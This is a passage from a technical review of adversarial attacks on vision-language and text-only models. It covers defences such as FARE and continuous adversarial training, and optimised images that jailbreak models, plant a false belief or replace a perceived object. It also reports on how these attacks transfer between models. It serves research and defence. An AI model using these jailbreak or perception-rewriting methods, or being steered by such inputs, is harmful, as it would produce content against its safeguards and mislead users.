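In the earlier example, an attacker could reverse the faint speckle by moving each pixel about 5 steps. Adversarial training with that bound reverses the speckle in every training picture. A classifier that relies on it then gets the answer wrong, so the updates push it towards patterns too strong for the attacker to reverse, such as visible shapes. The input is still continuous, but following the gradient now helps the attacker little. The classifier does worse on ordinary pictures because it has given up a pattern that did predict the class.

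### An encoder with a stable output

LLaVA and many similar models use the image encoder from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned pictures. An earlier defence called TeCoA retrained this encoder to sort attacked photographs into ImageNet's classes. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that this training uses only ImageNet's class names, so it can distort the encoder's response to everything else. They add that it depends only on the direction of the output vector, while LLaVA also uses the vector's length.

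Their own method, FARE, needs no labels. It compares the retrained encoder φ with a frozen copy of the original:

$$L(\phi, x) = \max_{\|z-x\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon} \big\|\phi(z) - \phi_{\mathrm{org}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

Here z is any picture within the bound around x. A small loss means that no permitted change moves the output far from what the original encoder gave for the clean picture. Since z may also be x itself, the output for clean pictures stays nearly the same, so the new encoder can replace the original in LLaVA without retraining the adapter or the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues trained for two passes through ImageNet, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP.

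They then tested LLaVA-1.5 with each encoder. They used one set of attacks to try to spoil the model's captions and answers, and another to try to make it produce one of six chosen sentences. The second set used 10,000 optimisation steps on each of 25 pictures per sentence. Captions are scored by CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100. The other figures are percentages.

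| Encoder (training bound) | Captions, clean | Captions, 4/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 4/255 | Chosen sentence produced, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 0.0 | 100 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 31.7 | 0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 23.0 | 2 |
| FARE (4/255) | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 30.5 | 0 |

The last column is hard to explain by continuity alone. The pixels, the adapter, the language model and the attacker's access to gradients were the same in every row, yet successful attacks fell from 150 out of 150 to none. The other columns show that the defence was partial, since under attack the retrained models answered only a third to a half as many questions correctly as they did on clean pictures.

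The weakness also seems to be in the encoder. Schlarmann and colleagues made attack images on OpenFlamingo, which has the same CLIP encoder as LLaVA but a different language model. Those images cut LLaVA's caption score to 25.5. With the FARE encoder, LLaVA scored 108.8 on the same images.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested refusals with Qi and colleagues' attack and 40 harmful requests. LLaVA with the original encoder complied with 12 requests when the picture was clean, and with 24, 28 and 36 under bounds of 16/255, 32/255 and 64/255. With the FARE encoder, it complied with 13, 15, 16 and 23. A better encoder can't help with the dozen requests that LLaVA grants even with a clean picture, but FARE removed most of the attack's effect even at eight times the bound it was trained on. That result is suspiciously good, and they warn that the test is preliminary and may overestimate robustness.

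### Stronger attacks and heavier training

The results of Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, support that suspicion. They retrained FARE for larger pictures and again tried to make LLaVA produce chosen captions. The encoder gave partial protection at 4/255, but the attack largely succeeded at 8/255. An attacker who can dictate a caption by moving pixels 8 steps could presumably override a refusal by moving them 32, so the low refusal figures are probably partly due to a weak attack.

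Malik and colleagues attribute FARE's limit to its objective, which ties the new encoder's outputs to the old one's. They compared FARE's encoder with one of the same size that had seen attacked images throughout its training on web images and captions. They also tried adversarial training on LLaVA's adapter and language model. The table averages results over two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets, under an attack that combines several runs.

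| Encoder | Adversarial training of the rest of LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, 8/255 | Questions, clean | Questions, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | no | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.6 | 0 |
| Original CLIP | yes | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5 | 0 |
| FARE | no | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5 | 14.2 |
| Adversarially trained from the start | no | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9 | 25.9 |
| Adversarially trained from the start | yes | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4 | 30.2 |

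In the second row, adversarial training of everything behind a fragile encoder gave no protection and nearly halved the caption score on clean pictures. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing and describe the result as "a completely crashed model". The language model apparently can't learn to undo the damage once the encoder's output has moved too far. Malik and colleagues measured that movement by the cosine similarity between the features of a clean picture and those of its attacked version. The similarity was 0.53 for the original CLIP and about 0.95 for their best model.

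The kind of training matters as well as the amount. An encoder trained only to classify attacked ImageNet photographs did worse than FARE on both tasks under the combined attack. *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) likewise argues that light retraining of CLIP has to give up either robustness or ordinary performance.

Wang and colleagues also attacked their encoder, ΔCLIP, throughout its training on web data. It correctly classified 74.8% of clean ImageNet photographs and 60.0% of those attacked at 4/255, whereas an original CLIP encoder scored 76.6% and 0%. The 1.8-point gap in clean accuracy probably understates the loss from adversarial training, because ΔCLIP is a larger network and learned from more data. When they also trained LLaVA adversarially on top of ΔCLIP, ordinary pixel attacks began to produce something like written text in the picture. An attacker who can no longer exploit faint patterns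 may have to add visible content instead.

### Retraining a discrete tokeniser

Bhagwatkar and colleagues applied the same idea to models that turn a picture into tokens. They retrained only the encoder in front of the quantiser and left the codebook, the language model and everything else frozen:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}}\; \max_{\|\delta\|_{\infty}\le\varepsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{T}\big\| h_i^{\theta}(x+\delta) - h_i^{\theta_{\mathrm{orig}}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

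Here h_i is the encoder's i-th output vector before rounding to the codebook, and D is the set of training pictures. The training took one pass through ImageNet, with ten attack steps per picture.

One test used UniTok, a tokeniser that can classify pictures by comparing them with class names and also feeds a chat model built on LLaMA-2-7B. The classification attack went through the whole system, with a substitute gradient for the quantiser. At 2/255, the original UniTok got every picture wrong in three collections. After retraining at 8/255, its accuracy at 4/255 was 82.7% on Imagenette (ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes), 43.9% on Caltech101 and 23.6% on the full ImageNet. The spread is large partly because ImageNet has a thousand classes, many of them closely related, so a small change to a picture can move it into a wrong class.

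The next table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over those three collections and, for the chat model, over three collections of questions about images.

| Training bound | Classification, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | Questions, clean | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 66.9 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
| 4/255 | 82.4 | 60.3 | 36.0 | 62.5 | 45.2 | 35.2 |
| 8/255 | 77.8 | 65.1 | 50.1 | 59.1 | 47.1 | 39.4 |
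| 12/255 | 72.8 | 61.8 | 51.5 | 57.5 | 47.0 | 40.0 |
| 16/255 | 66.7 | 58.7 | 49.3 | 54.6 | 45.6 | 38.6 |

Retraining at 8/255 raised the chat model's accuracy under attack at 2/255 from 10.0% to 47.1%, but lowered its accuracy on clean pictures from 66.9% to 59.1%. Larger training bounds soon stop helping. The model trained at 16/255 did worse than the one trained at 12/255 in every test, including those on attacked pictures.

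The protection also weakens as the attacker's bound grows. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested larger bounds on UniTok only with a weaker attack, which targets only the tokeniser. Under this attack, the version retrained at 8/255 had an ImageNet accuracy of 61.5% at a bound of 4/255, 42.9% at 8/255 and 3.8% at 16/255. The stronger attack reduced accuracy to 23.6% at 4/255, so the true accuracy at the larger bounds must also be lower than these figures.

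Retraining the tokeniser alone preserves more of its accuracy on a different task than retraining the whole system does. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested this with a second tokeniser, TiTok. Adversarially training the tokeniser and a classifier together on Imagenette gave 79.4% accuracy under attack at 2/255, against 64.4% for the tokeniser alone. But when they moved the tokenisers to a different task, finding the right picture for a combined image and text query, the jointly trained one had a clean accuracy of 15.2%, against 60.4% for the one trained alone and 71.8% for the original. Joint training had made the tokeniser robust mainly at the task it trained on.

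Rounding to the codebook has opposite effects before and after this training. In the original TiTok, even attacks that failed to change the final answer usually changed most of a picture's 128 tokens. After retraining at 8/255 or more, the tokeniser-only attacks changed an average of zero tokens. A continuous encoder passes any remaining shift in its output to the language model, but a quantiser removes that shift if the vector stays nearest to the same codebook entry.

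### Decoded attack pictures

Discrete tokenisers come with a decoder that turns tokens back into a picture, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues could see how an attack had changed the tokens. They attacked UniTok in two ways. The first attack changed a picture until the tokeniser's output vectors came close to those of a chosen target picture. The decoded picture visibly shifted towards the target, and the model misclassified both the attacked picture and the decoded one. The second attack pushed the final classification towards a chosen class. The classification changed, but the decoded picture still looked like the original, and the model classified it correctly.

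A model can therefore fail in at least two places. The first attack corrupts the tokeniser's description of the picture. The second seems to leave most of that description intact and exploit how later parts of the system process it. However, the evidence is a few example pictures, and a decoder trained on ordinary token sequences may smooth away unusual details that the classifier still responds to. With the retrained tokeniser, the classifier labelled all of these examples correctly.

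### The counterpart for text models

A similar experiment is possible with text-only models, by attacking the embeddings during training and then testing with real tokens. Developers had already tried training against GCG strings, in a costly method called R2D2. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced GCG with ten gradient steps on the embeddings of the request, which cut the total number of passes by a factor of at least 299. Their main method, CAT, minimises

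$$-\mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\theta}(y \mid x+\delta) - \log f_{\theta}(\hat{y} \mid x+\delta)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}\big[\log f_{\theta}(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where x is a harmful request, ŷ a harmful reply, y a refusal, and δ the change to the embeddings that makes ŷ most probable. The first bracket teaches the model to refuse even after the attack. The last term, on ordinary instructions x′ with answers y′, preserves its usefulness. FARE asks for the same output with or without the attack, while CAT asks for a refusal wherever the attacker moves the request.

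Xhonneux and colleagues limited each change to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, so the attack almost never reaches another token's embedding. The models nevertheless became harder to break with real tokens. When they fine-tuned one of the models on the same data without the attacks, it became no harder to break, so the improvement came from the attacks. They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 implies that the correlation rests on only four models.

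Fu and Wang (2026) tested CAT on six models in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*. The table gives GCG's success rate over 100 harmful requests, with five tries per request, and a usefulness score, which is the percentage of ordinary replies that a judge model preferred to those of an older OpenAI model.

| Model | GCG, before | GCG, after | Usefulness, before | Usefulness, after |
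|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6 | 12.6 | 76.9 | 36.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6 | 7.4 | 91.0 | 15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B | 41.0 | 23.6 | 86.7 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2 | 3.4 | 86.0 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 | 20.6 | 91.1 | 77.1 |
| Gemma-2B | 41.8 | 18.0 | 64.0 | 41.8 |

Most of the models lost much of their usefulness, and Mistral lost nearly all of it. Fu and Wang's modified training also evens out how strongly the embedding table stretches different directions. It kept Vicuna's usefulness at 65.1 with a GCG rate of 16.4%, but it did not help every model.

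They also offer a proof that training on embeddings should protect against attacks on the input. It concerns a simplified transformer that sees N examples of a linear relationship and predicts the next value, while an attacker alters the last M examples by up to ρ each. Their upper limit on the error is proportional to

$$\frac{(1+M\rho^2/N^2)\,\sum_i \sigma_i^4}{\sigma_{\min}^4+\varepsilon^4}$$

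plus a constant, where the σ's measure how strongly the embedding matrix stretches each direction. Training with a larger bound ε lowers the limit. But the inputs in this model are themselves continuous, so the proof says little about jumps between real tokens, which are what made the result surprising.

Attacks that reword the request get past this training more easily than GCG does. *MixAT* (2025) tested several attacks on each model. Training a Llama-3 model with CAT cut GCG's success rate from 47.5% to 7.5%, but the rate for PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, went from 67.5% to 70.0%. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell from 90.0% to 82.5%. On another model, Zephyr, that share was 67.5% with CAT alone and 15.0% when the training also included reworded requests with the embedding attack applied on top of them.

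Xhonneux and colleagues found a related flaw in their own models and in R2D2's. The models had partly learned to refuse requests because of their style instead of their content. The harmful requests in the training data are mostly blunt commands. The models tended to refuse blunt commands, whether harmful or harmless, and to accept the same requests when politely worded.

Some of the protection extends beyond the attacks used in training. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites theory and experiments in which training against added strings of one length also protected models against quadratically longer ones. Adding more input therefore helps an attacker less against a model trained this way.

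### The limits of a small bound

These results rule out the strongest form of the continuous-input explanation, that any network with continuous input must be easy to attack. They count less against a weaker form, because the retrained networks resist only small changes to the image, and an attacker trying to override a refusal can change it without limit. FARE's objective can't protect against unlimited changes even in principle, because they can turn any photograph into any other, and an encoder that gave the same output for all photographs couldn't tell them apart. Protection against such changes would need something closer to CAT's objective, which teaches the model to refuse the request whatever the picture looks like.

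Continuous input also helps the defender. Adversarial training needs a fresh attack on every example at every step, which is practical for images because gradient descent finds those attacks with little compute. For text, R2D2, which trains against discrete token attacks, needed about 128 times as many passes per example as CAT, which trains against continuous attacks on the embeddings.

The retraining experiments don't directly compare pictures with text either. Schlarmann and colleagues changed LLaVA's encoder and left the language model alone, so a text-only GCG string should work as well as before, but they didn't run GCG. On an ordinary LLaVA, Bailey and colleagues had found that a pixel attack limited to 8/255 was slightly better than GCG at overriding refusals. Running both attacks on a model with a retrained encoder would show whether GCG then does better. If it did, pictures would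 be harder to attack than text under a small bound, even though their pixels are still continuous.

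## Whether attack images act through the model's concepts

Retraining shows that what a network has learned partly determines how easy it is to attack, but not what a successful attack image does inside the model. The image might work through the categories the model uses for ordinary inputs, or it might push the model into a state that no ordinary input produces. The answer may differ between stages of the model. For example, an attack image could produce vectors unlike those of any photograph or sentence, and those vectors could still trigger ordinary processing in the language model.

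### Effects beyond the optimised target

Fort made language models produce random tokens on demand, which required no concepts. There is no reason to expect such an attack to change replies to other requests. However, the image that Qi and colleagues optimised on 66 derogatory sentences raised compliance with requests for disinformation and violence, which the sentences did not mention. A further test on 1,000 harmful prompts gave similar results. The hostile replies also targeted groups that the sentences did not name.

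The automated toxicity test on MiniGPT-4 gives more detail because its classifier scores each kind of toxicity separately. The table shows the percentage of replies containing each kind.

| Kind of toxicity | Ordinary picture | Pixel attack, no limit | Token attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attack | 2.7 | 17.4 | 7.0 |
| Severe toxicity | 1.5 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Threat | 2.0 | 7.0 | 4.8 |
| Profanity | 25.1 | 43.3 | 40.4 |
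| Sexually explicit | 12.2 | 14.6 | 14.9 |

Identity attacks, the kind closest to the 66 sentences, rose more than sixfold, while sexually explicit text hardly changed. If the picture had removed all of the model's restraint, every kind of harmful text should have increased. The effect seems to have spread more to content that the model treats as related to the target, as one would expect if the picture worked through the model's categories. The token attack produced a weaker version of the same pattern, so the spread doesn't require a picture.

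A picture optimised on a single request can also generalise. Rando and colleagues optimised pictures for Chameleon on one harmful request and tried them on 80 others. With the tokenizer shortcuts in place, the pictures succeeded on 27.5% or 31.3% of the new requests, depending on the shortcut, compared with 17.5% for a GCG string optimised on one request. When optimised on ten requests, the pictures reached 53.8% and 72.5%, and GCG reached 50.0%. These attacks evidently weakened refusal in general, not just on the topic of the original request.

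Another of Qi and colleagues' experiments suggests that the attack pictures affected broad categories of content through fragile pixel patterns. The researchers added noise to each picture and used an image-generating model to clean it up, a defence called DiffPure. This cut the toxicity rate of the unlimited picture from 66.0% to between 31.0% and 33.8%, about the same as for an ordinary picture (34.8%). The most tightly limited picture kept more of its effect, with its rate falling from 53.6% to between 37.5% and 49.8%.

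Qi and colleagues' comparison with prompt tuning explains how both can be true. Prompt tuning usually produces vectors that match no words, but the model still performs its task with the knowledge and skills it already had. On this view, an attack image is an abnormal input, but the model's reasoning from it is ordinary.

### The Eiffel Tower experiment

Bailey and colleagues tested this more directly by training a picture to have the same effect as a sentence. The sentence told LLaVA that the Eiffel Tower now stood in Rome, next to the Colosseum. They wanted a picture x that satisfied

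$$M(x,\, c) \approx M(I,\, p + c)$$

for every user message c. Here M gives the model's next-token probabilities, p is the sentence about Rome and I is an ordinary picture. The left side is the model's response to the attack picture with no sentence, and the right side is its response to an ordinary picture with the sentence typed in front of the message.

They matched probabilities instead of written replies because the sentence rarely changes a reply. A model asked for the capital of the United States gives the same answer with or without the sentence saying the tower has moved, but the sentence may slightly change the probabilities of the words the model doesn't choose. The optimisation used 52,000 general instructions and 30,000 copies of requests to repeat the previous sentence. The repetition requests probably mattered a great deal, since a picture can match the model's response to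 them only if it carries the content of the sentence.

The starting picture showed a French village. Bailey and colleagues then asked 20 questions whose answers depend on whether the Eiffel Tower is in Paris or Rome, and judged the replies by hand.

| Input | Answers consistent with Rome (%) |
|---|---|
| Sentence typed as text | 100 |
| Picture, no limit | 85 |
| Picture, 64/255 | 70 |
| Picture, 32/255 | 40 |
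| Picture, 16/255 | 10 |
| Picture, 8/255 | 5 |
| Picture, 4/255 or less | 0 |
| Ordinary picture | 0 |

When asked which river runs beside the tower, the model named the Tiber. The sentence doesn't mention a river, so the model must have combined the false premise with what it already knew about Rome. This is good evidence that the language model processes an attack picture's message with its ordinary concepts, at least after the message has reached it.

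However, the picture that worked for Bailey and colleagues must have carried the sentence in a form unlike the sentence's own vectors. They had first tried to move the picture's embedding close to the sentence's embedding, but it never came close enough to affect the model's behaviour much. A picture could plausibly carry a sentence in another form, since Kuratov and colleagues could store hundreds of tokens in a single optimised vector that matched no word.

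The effect also needed large changes to the picture. At 8/255, only one answer in 20 was consistent with Rome, although a picture changed within the same limit made LLaVA produce an exact sentence 99% of the time. Making a model output a fixed string takes less control than planting a belief that it will use in new answers. The test was small, and its one false fact may be easier or harder to plant than others.

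### What attack images do to a model's activations

Two studies from 2026 looked for the effect of jailbreak images inside vision-language models. *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (2026) measures how far a picture moves the model's activations, Δh, and then how much of that movement lies along a "jailbreak direction" d:

$$s(x) = \Delta h(x) \cdot d$$

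The direction d is the average activation when a jailbreak succeeds minus the average when the model refuses. The paper concludes that a jailbreak corresponds to a distinct internal state.

*A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares how jailbreak images and harmless images shift a model's internal activations. In one layer of LLaVA-1.5-7B, the directions of the two shifts overlapped by 0.949, where 1 means identical, and the overlap was at least 0.75 in all 15 conditions tested. Jailbreak images mostly shifted the activations further in the same direction. Subtracting that shift restored refusals, while subtracting an equally large shift in a random direction did not. The paper suggests that the shared direction represents the presence of an image, and that jailbreak images exaggerate it.

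These findings are compatible if ordinary pictures move the model toward the same "distinct state", but not as far. The attack would then exploit something the model does with every picture, though "a picture is present" is a very simple concept. This can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary pictures made several newer models refuse more often.

### Attack images rarely work on other models

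If an attack image relied on a concept that many models share, it should work on many of them. Ilyas and colleagues used this reasoning to explain why adversarial examples transfer between image classifiers. But images that get vision-language models to answer requests they would otherwise refuse mostly don't transfer to other models.

The largest study is *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, by Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2025). It covered more than 40 open models, most of them from the Prismatic family, which combines different image encoders and language models in the same basic design. The researchers optimised images against 30 of the models, one at a time. Each image jailbroke the model it was optimised against, usually within 500 gradient steps, but had almost no effect on the others, even those with the same image encoder or language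 model.

They then optimised each picture against eight models at once. Each one worked on all eight after about as many steps as it took to attack a single model, but still failed on every model outside the group.

The same picture worked only on close relatives of the model or models it was optimised on. Schaeffer and colleagues used the language model Claude 3 Opus to score how harmful and helpful the replies were. A picture optimised on one model raised that model's score to about 87.5%. On models that started from the same weights but were trained on some additional data, scores rose from about 15% to between 40% and 60%. The effect also faded as a single model continued training. A picture made after one pass through the training data gave a score of about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% with no attack. Transfer was nearly complete when the group of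 eight were very close relatives of the target.

Rando and colleagues took attacks made on the 7-billion-parameter Chameleon and tested them on two other models, a larger Chameleon and a version of LLaVA-1.6 built on Llama 3. The figures are success rates in percent on 80 requests not used in the optimisation.

| Attack | Requests used to make it | Chameleon-30B | LLaVA-1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 0.0 | 8.8 |
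| Picture, either shortcut | 1, 10 or 20 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GCG | 1 | 2.5 | 21.3 |
| GCG | 10 | 6.3 | 41.3 |
| GCG | 20 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

The attack images added one success in 80 on LLaVA, and all six versions added the same amount, so the optimisation probably contributed nothing. GCG, a text attack, did much better with ten requests but fell below the no-attack rate with 20. Text attacks can therefore transfer where image attacks do not, though the 41.3% is the best of three very uneven results.

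Some early attacks did transfer, as Qi and colleagues found when pictures made on one of three models raised the toxicity of the other two. A picture from MiniGPT-4 raised InstructBLIP's toxicity rate from 34.2% to 57.5% and LLaVA's from 9.2% to 17.9%, though these figures are the best of four pictures for each pair of models. Making continuations more toxic is also easier than getting a useful answer to a harmful request, which Schaeffer and colleagues required. Bailey and colleagues required an exact sentence, and their pictures never succeeded when moved between LLaVA and BLIP-2 in either direction. A picture made on LLaVA and InstructBLIP together succeeded on 99.8% and 80.6% of messages to those two models, but on none to BLIP-2. It still lowered BLIP-2's loss from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so it had some effect on that model.

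### Shared data and private representations

One explanation for why text attacks transfer better than image attacks comes from Gupta and colleagues, who argue that models trained on similar data learn similar functions from input to output, so a change to an input they all receive should affect them alike. A change defined in one model's internal coordinates has no particular meaning in another's.

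They prove this for a simple case. Let a network turn an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and compute its output as a weighted sum:

$$f(x) = w \cdot \phi(x)$$

A second network stores the same information in rotated coordinates and uses weights rotated to match:

$$\tilde\phi(x) = Q^{-1}\phi(x), \qquad \tilde w = Q^{\top} w$$

The rotations cancel, so the two networks give the same output for every input. An attack that changes x therefore has the same effect on both outputs.

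Now suppose the attacker adds a vector δ to the internal representation. The first network's output changes by w·δ and the second's by w·Qδ. For a given length of δ, the strongest attack on the first network points along w. The share of its effect that carries over to the second network is then

$$R = \frac{w \cdot Qw}{\lVert w \rVert^2} = \cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between w and its rotated copy. In two dimensions, a rotation of 60 degrees preserves half of the effect, one of 90 degrees removes it, and one of 180 degrees reverses it.

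With thousands of dimensions, a random rotation almost always turns w nearly perpendicular to itself. R is equally likely to be positive or negative, so its average is zero and the second network is as likely to move away from the attacker's goal as towards it. The average size of the effect, ignoring its sign, is approximately

$$\mathbb{E}\,|R| \approx \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi H}}$$

For H = 4,096, the width of many 7- and 8-billion-parameter language models, this gives √(2/12,868), or about 1.2%, so the attack would lose nearly 99% of its effect on average. The same paper's bound puts the chance of preserving at least a tenth of the effect, in either direction, below three in a billion.

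Real networks differ by more than a random rotation, as Gupta and colleagues acknowledge. The argument also doesn't apply directly to pictures, because pixels are shared data too. If two vision-language models responded identically to every picture, the same pixel attack would work on both, even if their internal coordinates differed. Gupta and colleagues treat pixels as data when they attack image classifiers, but compare them with internal changes when they attack vision-language models, because the language model receives a picture as vectors from an adapter that is unique to each model. This comparison depends on whether separately trained adapters respond differently to the same picture, which the proof can't show and experiments would have to test.

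### Experiments on internal coordinates

Gupta and colleagues first tested ten image classifiers that had the same design and training data but different random starting weights. Pixel attacks transferred between them, but attacks on the internal activations transferred only occasionally, at an early layer, even though they worked well on the networks they were made for.

In an experiment on language models, researchers optimised a soft prompt of 80 free vectors placed before a harmful request. The vectors hardly ever increased harmful replies when used on other models of the same width, such as Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B. However, the attack results varied a lot from run to run even on the original model, so this is only limited evidence that the vectors don't transfer.

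To get models with similar coordinates, they then continued training a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three different datasets and saved copies along the way, which gave them 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between the activations of any two of the 13 was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models. This supports the idea that an attack on vectors needs matching coordinates to transfer, although the related models were also alike in many other ways.

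In vision-language models, the obstacle to transfer seems to be the adapter, since the language models themselves responded to the same vectors in similar ways. Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors that 100 small photographs produced at different stages. Just after the adapter, no two models had similar vectors, but by the last layer, models built on the same language model had similar ones again. When the researchers optimised the vectors leaving the adapter, without requiring any picture to produce them, the attack transferred.

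Schaeffer and colleagues had found the same obstacle by another method. They compared two models with the same encoder, language model and initial adapter weights. For one, they trained the adapter alone before training it together with the language model. A picture that broke one model had no effect on the other.

If two models convert the same pixels into different vectors, an attack picture can act through concepts that both models have and still work on only one of them. An attack's failure to transfer is therefore evidence that the pixels don't have a shared meaning across models, but it doesn't show how the language model uses the vectors.

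### Too much freedom for the attacker

Schaeffer and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on the number of possible inputs. Their pictures can take about 10^1,900,000 forms, while a GCG string of 20 tokens can take at most about 10^104. With so many pictures to choose from, the optimiser can find one that exploits the peculiarities of a single model, or of eight models at once. Having so many possible pictures would then make a successful attack easy to find but unlikely to work on other models.

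If so, limiting the attacker's freedom should improve transfer, and a recent attack supports this. *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a single picture made on Qwen2-VL-7B with a method that keeps the optimiser from relying on fragile pixel details. On five other open models, the picture's average success rate on one set of harmful requests was 52.2%, compared with 6.0% for the plain requests and 5.6% for a picture made with Qi and colleagues' method. The gain was smaller on three commercial models, where the success rate on a milder set of requests rose from 20.0% to 32.3%.

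Part of the improvement came from text, because the attack also rewords the request. The next table separates the two, again in percent.

| Model | Reworded request, no picture | With unrestricted picture | With restricted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (attacked directly) | 10.2 | 63.3 | 72.7 |
| Qwen-VL | 10.4 | 27.7 | 71.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 0.4 | 2.3 | 35.8 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 91.2 | 80.0 | 92.9 |
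| GLM-4.1V | 2.1 | 9.4 | 30.0 |

The attack on LLaVA-1.6 worked without a picture. On the other three models not used in the optimisation, the restricted picture worked far better than either alternative, while the unrestricted picture worked well mainly on the model it was optimised on.

The restricted pictures contained shapes that resemble letters, while the unrestricted ones had no visible structure. Cui and colleagues think the shapes transfer because vision-language models generally learn to read text in pictures. Bailey and colleagues had earlier also seen text and objects appear in their attack patch when it moved to a new place each time, and the attack still worked after added noise and heavy image compression.

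These results weaken the claim that attack images can't transfer, and they suggest that transfer improves when the pixels contain something that many models recognise. The explanation from concepts is most convincing for images of that kind. But the results also imply that an unconstrained attacker usually finds a different kind of image, since the ordinary optimiser could have produced letter shapes but did not.

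### Changing what the model sees

The attacks described so far use a picture to change how the model behaves, while others change what the model recognizes in the picture. Bailey and colleagues draw this distinction. Their pictures hide instructions, while some earlier attacks that did transfer to unseen models changed the apparent content of the image.

A recent attack of the second kind is by Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026), in *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*. They took pairs of photographs, such as a dog and a cat, and changed the dog photograph until the vectors reaching Qwen3-VL's language model resembled those of the cat photograph. They matched the vectors position by position, so the vector for each region of the dog picture moved towards the vector for the same region of the cat picture. Their measure of similarity was

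$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos\left(f^{(i)}(x),\, f^{(i)}(x_{\text{target}})\right)$$

averaged over the four sets of vectors that this model receives. Here f with index i is the vector at position i and N is the number of positions.

A replacement counted as complete only if the model named the cat as the main object, confirmed that a cat was present and denied that there was a dog, each in a separate conversation. The table gives the results for 469 pairs in percent.

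| Perturbation bound | Qwen3-VL, new object confirmed | Qwen3-VL, complete replacement | Qwen2.5-VL, new object confirmed | Qwen2.5-VL, complete replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 35.0 | 8.7 | 38.8 | 6.8 |
| 4/255 | 80.6 | 38.2 | 79.5 | 33.0 |
| 8/255 | 98.3 | 64.4 | 96.4 | 66.1 |

As a control, Zhang and colleagues optimised pixels under the same bounds to make the model answer "cat" when asked for the main object. This attack did better on that question but much worse at making the model describe a cat freely or deny that the image showed a dog. Its rate of complete replacement stayed at about 24% even when the bound rose from 4/255 to 16/255. An attack can therefore dictate an answer without changing the object the model appears to see. The decoded pictures from the discrete tokeniser experiments suggested a similar distinction.

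A third attack, which compared pictures as wholes instead of position by position, made the model deny the original object in 7.5% of cases at a bound of 4/255 and 31% at 16/255. But the model named the new object only about 0.5% of the time.

The model often merged the two photographs into one coherent scene, even in some cases where the replacement counted as complete. In one, it described the target's tabby cat lying on the sunlit stone steps of the original dog photograph. Like the answer about the Tiber, this is ordinary reasoning about an abnormal input. But here the vectors resemble those of a real cat photograph, so even the language model's input is close to normal. The abnormal step happens in the encoder and adapter, which turned a picture of a dog into vectors similar to those for a cat.

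### Different verdicts for different attacks

Attacks that replace an object are the best evidence that attack images act through the model's concepts. The model's answers to separate questions agree on the new object, and *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) gives examples in which one altered picture changes the perceived object across captioning, locating, labelling and detecting. An attack that only forced a particular output would be unlikely to do this. Object-replacing attacks also seem to transfer between models more readily. Pictures that Schlarmann and colleagues made on OpenFlamingo spoiled LLaVA's captions because the two models share an encoder, whereas a shared encoder did not help the jailbreak pictures of Schaeffer and colleagues transfer. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* reports strong results on several open models from an attack that uses only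 the encoder. *Towards Highly Transferable Vision-Language Attack via Semantic-Augmented Dynamic Contrastive Interaction* (2026) reports transfer to commercial models including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5, although its attack alters text as well as pictures.

This evidence has limits. Position-by-position matching guarantees that a successful picture will give the language model input similar to the target's, so the method itself partly explains the coherent answers. Those answers also don't show that the encoder uses the tiny pixel patterns to recognise real cats. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues established that classifiers use such patterns to recognise real objects, but no similar experiment appears to exist for the encoders of current vision-language models. Zhang and colleagues did not test transfer, used a single language model as judge, and could not get their attack to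 converge on LLaVA-1.5 within the 500 steps they allowed.

For pictures that override refusals or plant instructions, the evidence that they act through the model's concepts is weaker at the input than in later processing. These pictures usually fail on other models, and the vectors they produce need not resemble those of any text or photograph. But their effects spread to related requests, and the model draws correct inferences from a planted premise. The language model's concepts explain what such a picture can achieve once its vectors arrive, but the ease of producing those vectors depends on the continuous input, the number of values the attacker controls and how the encoder and adapter respond to small changes.
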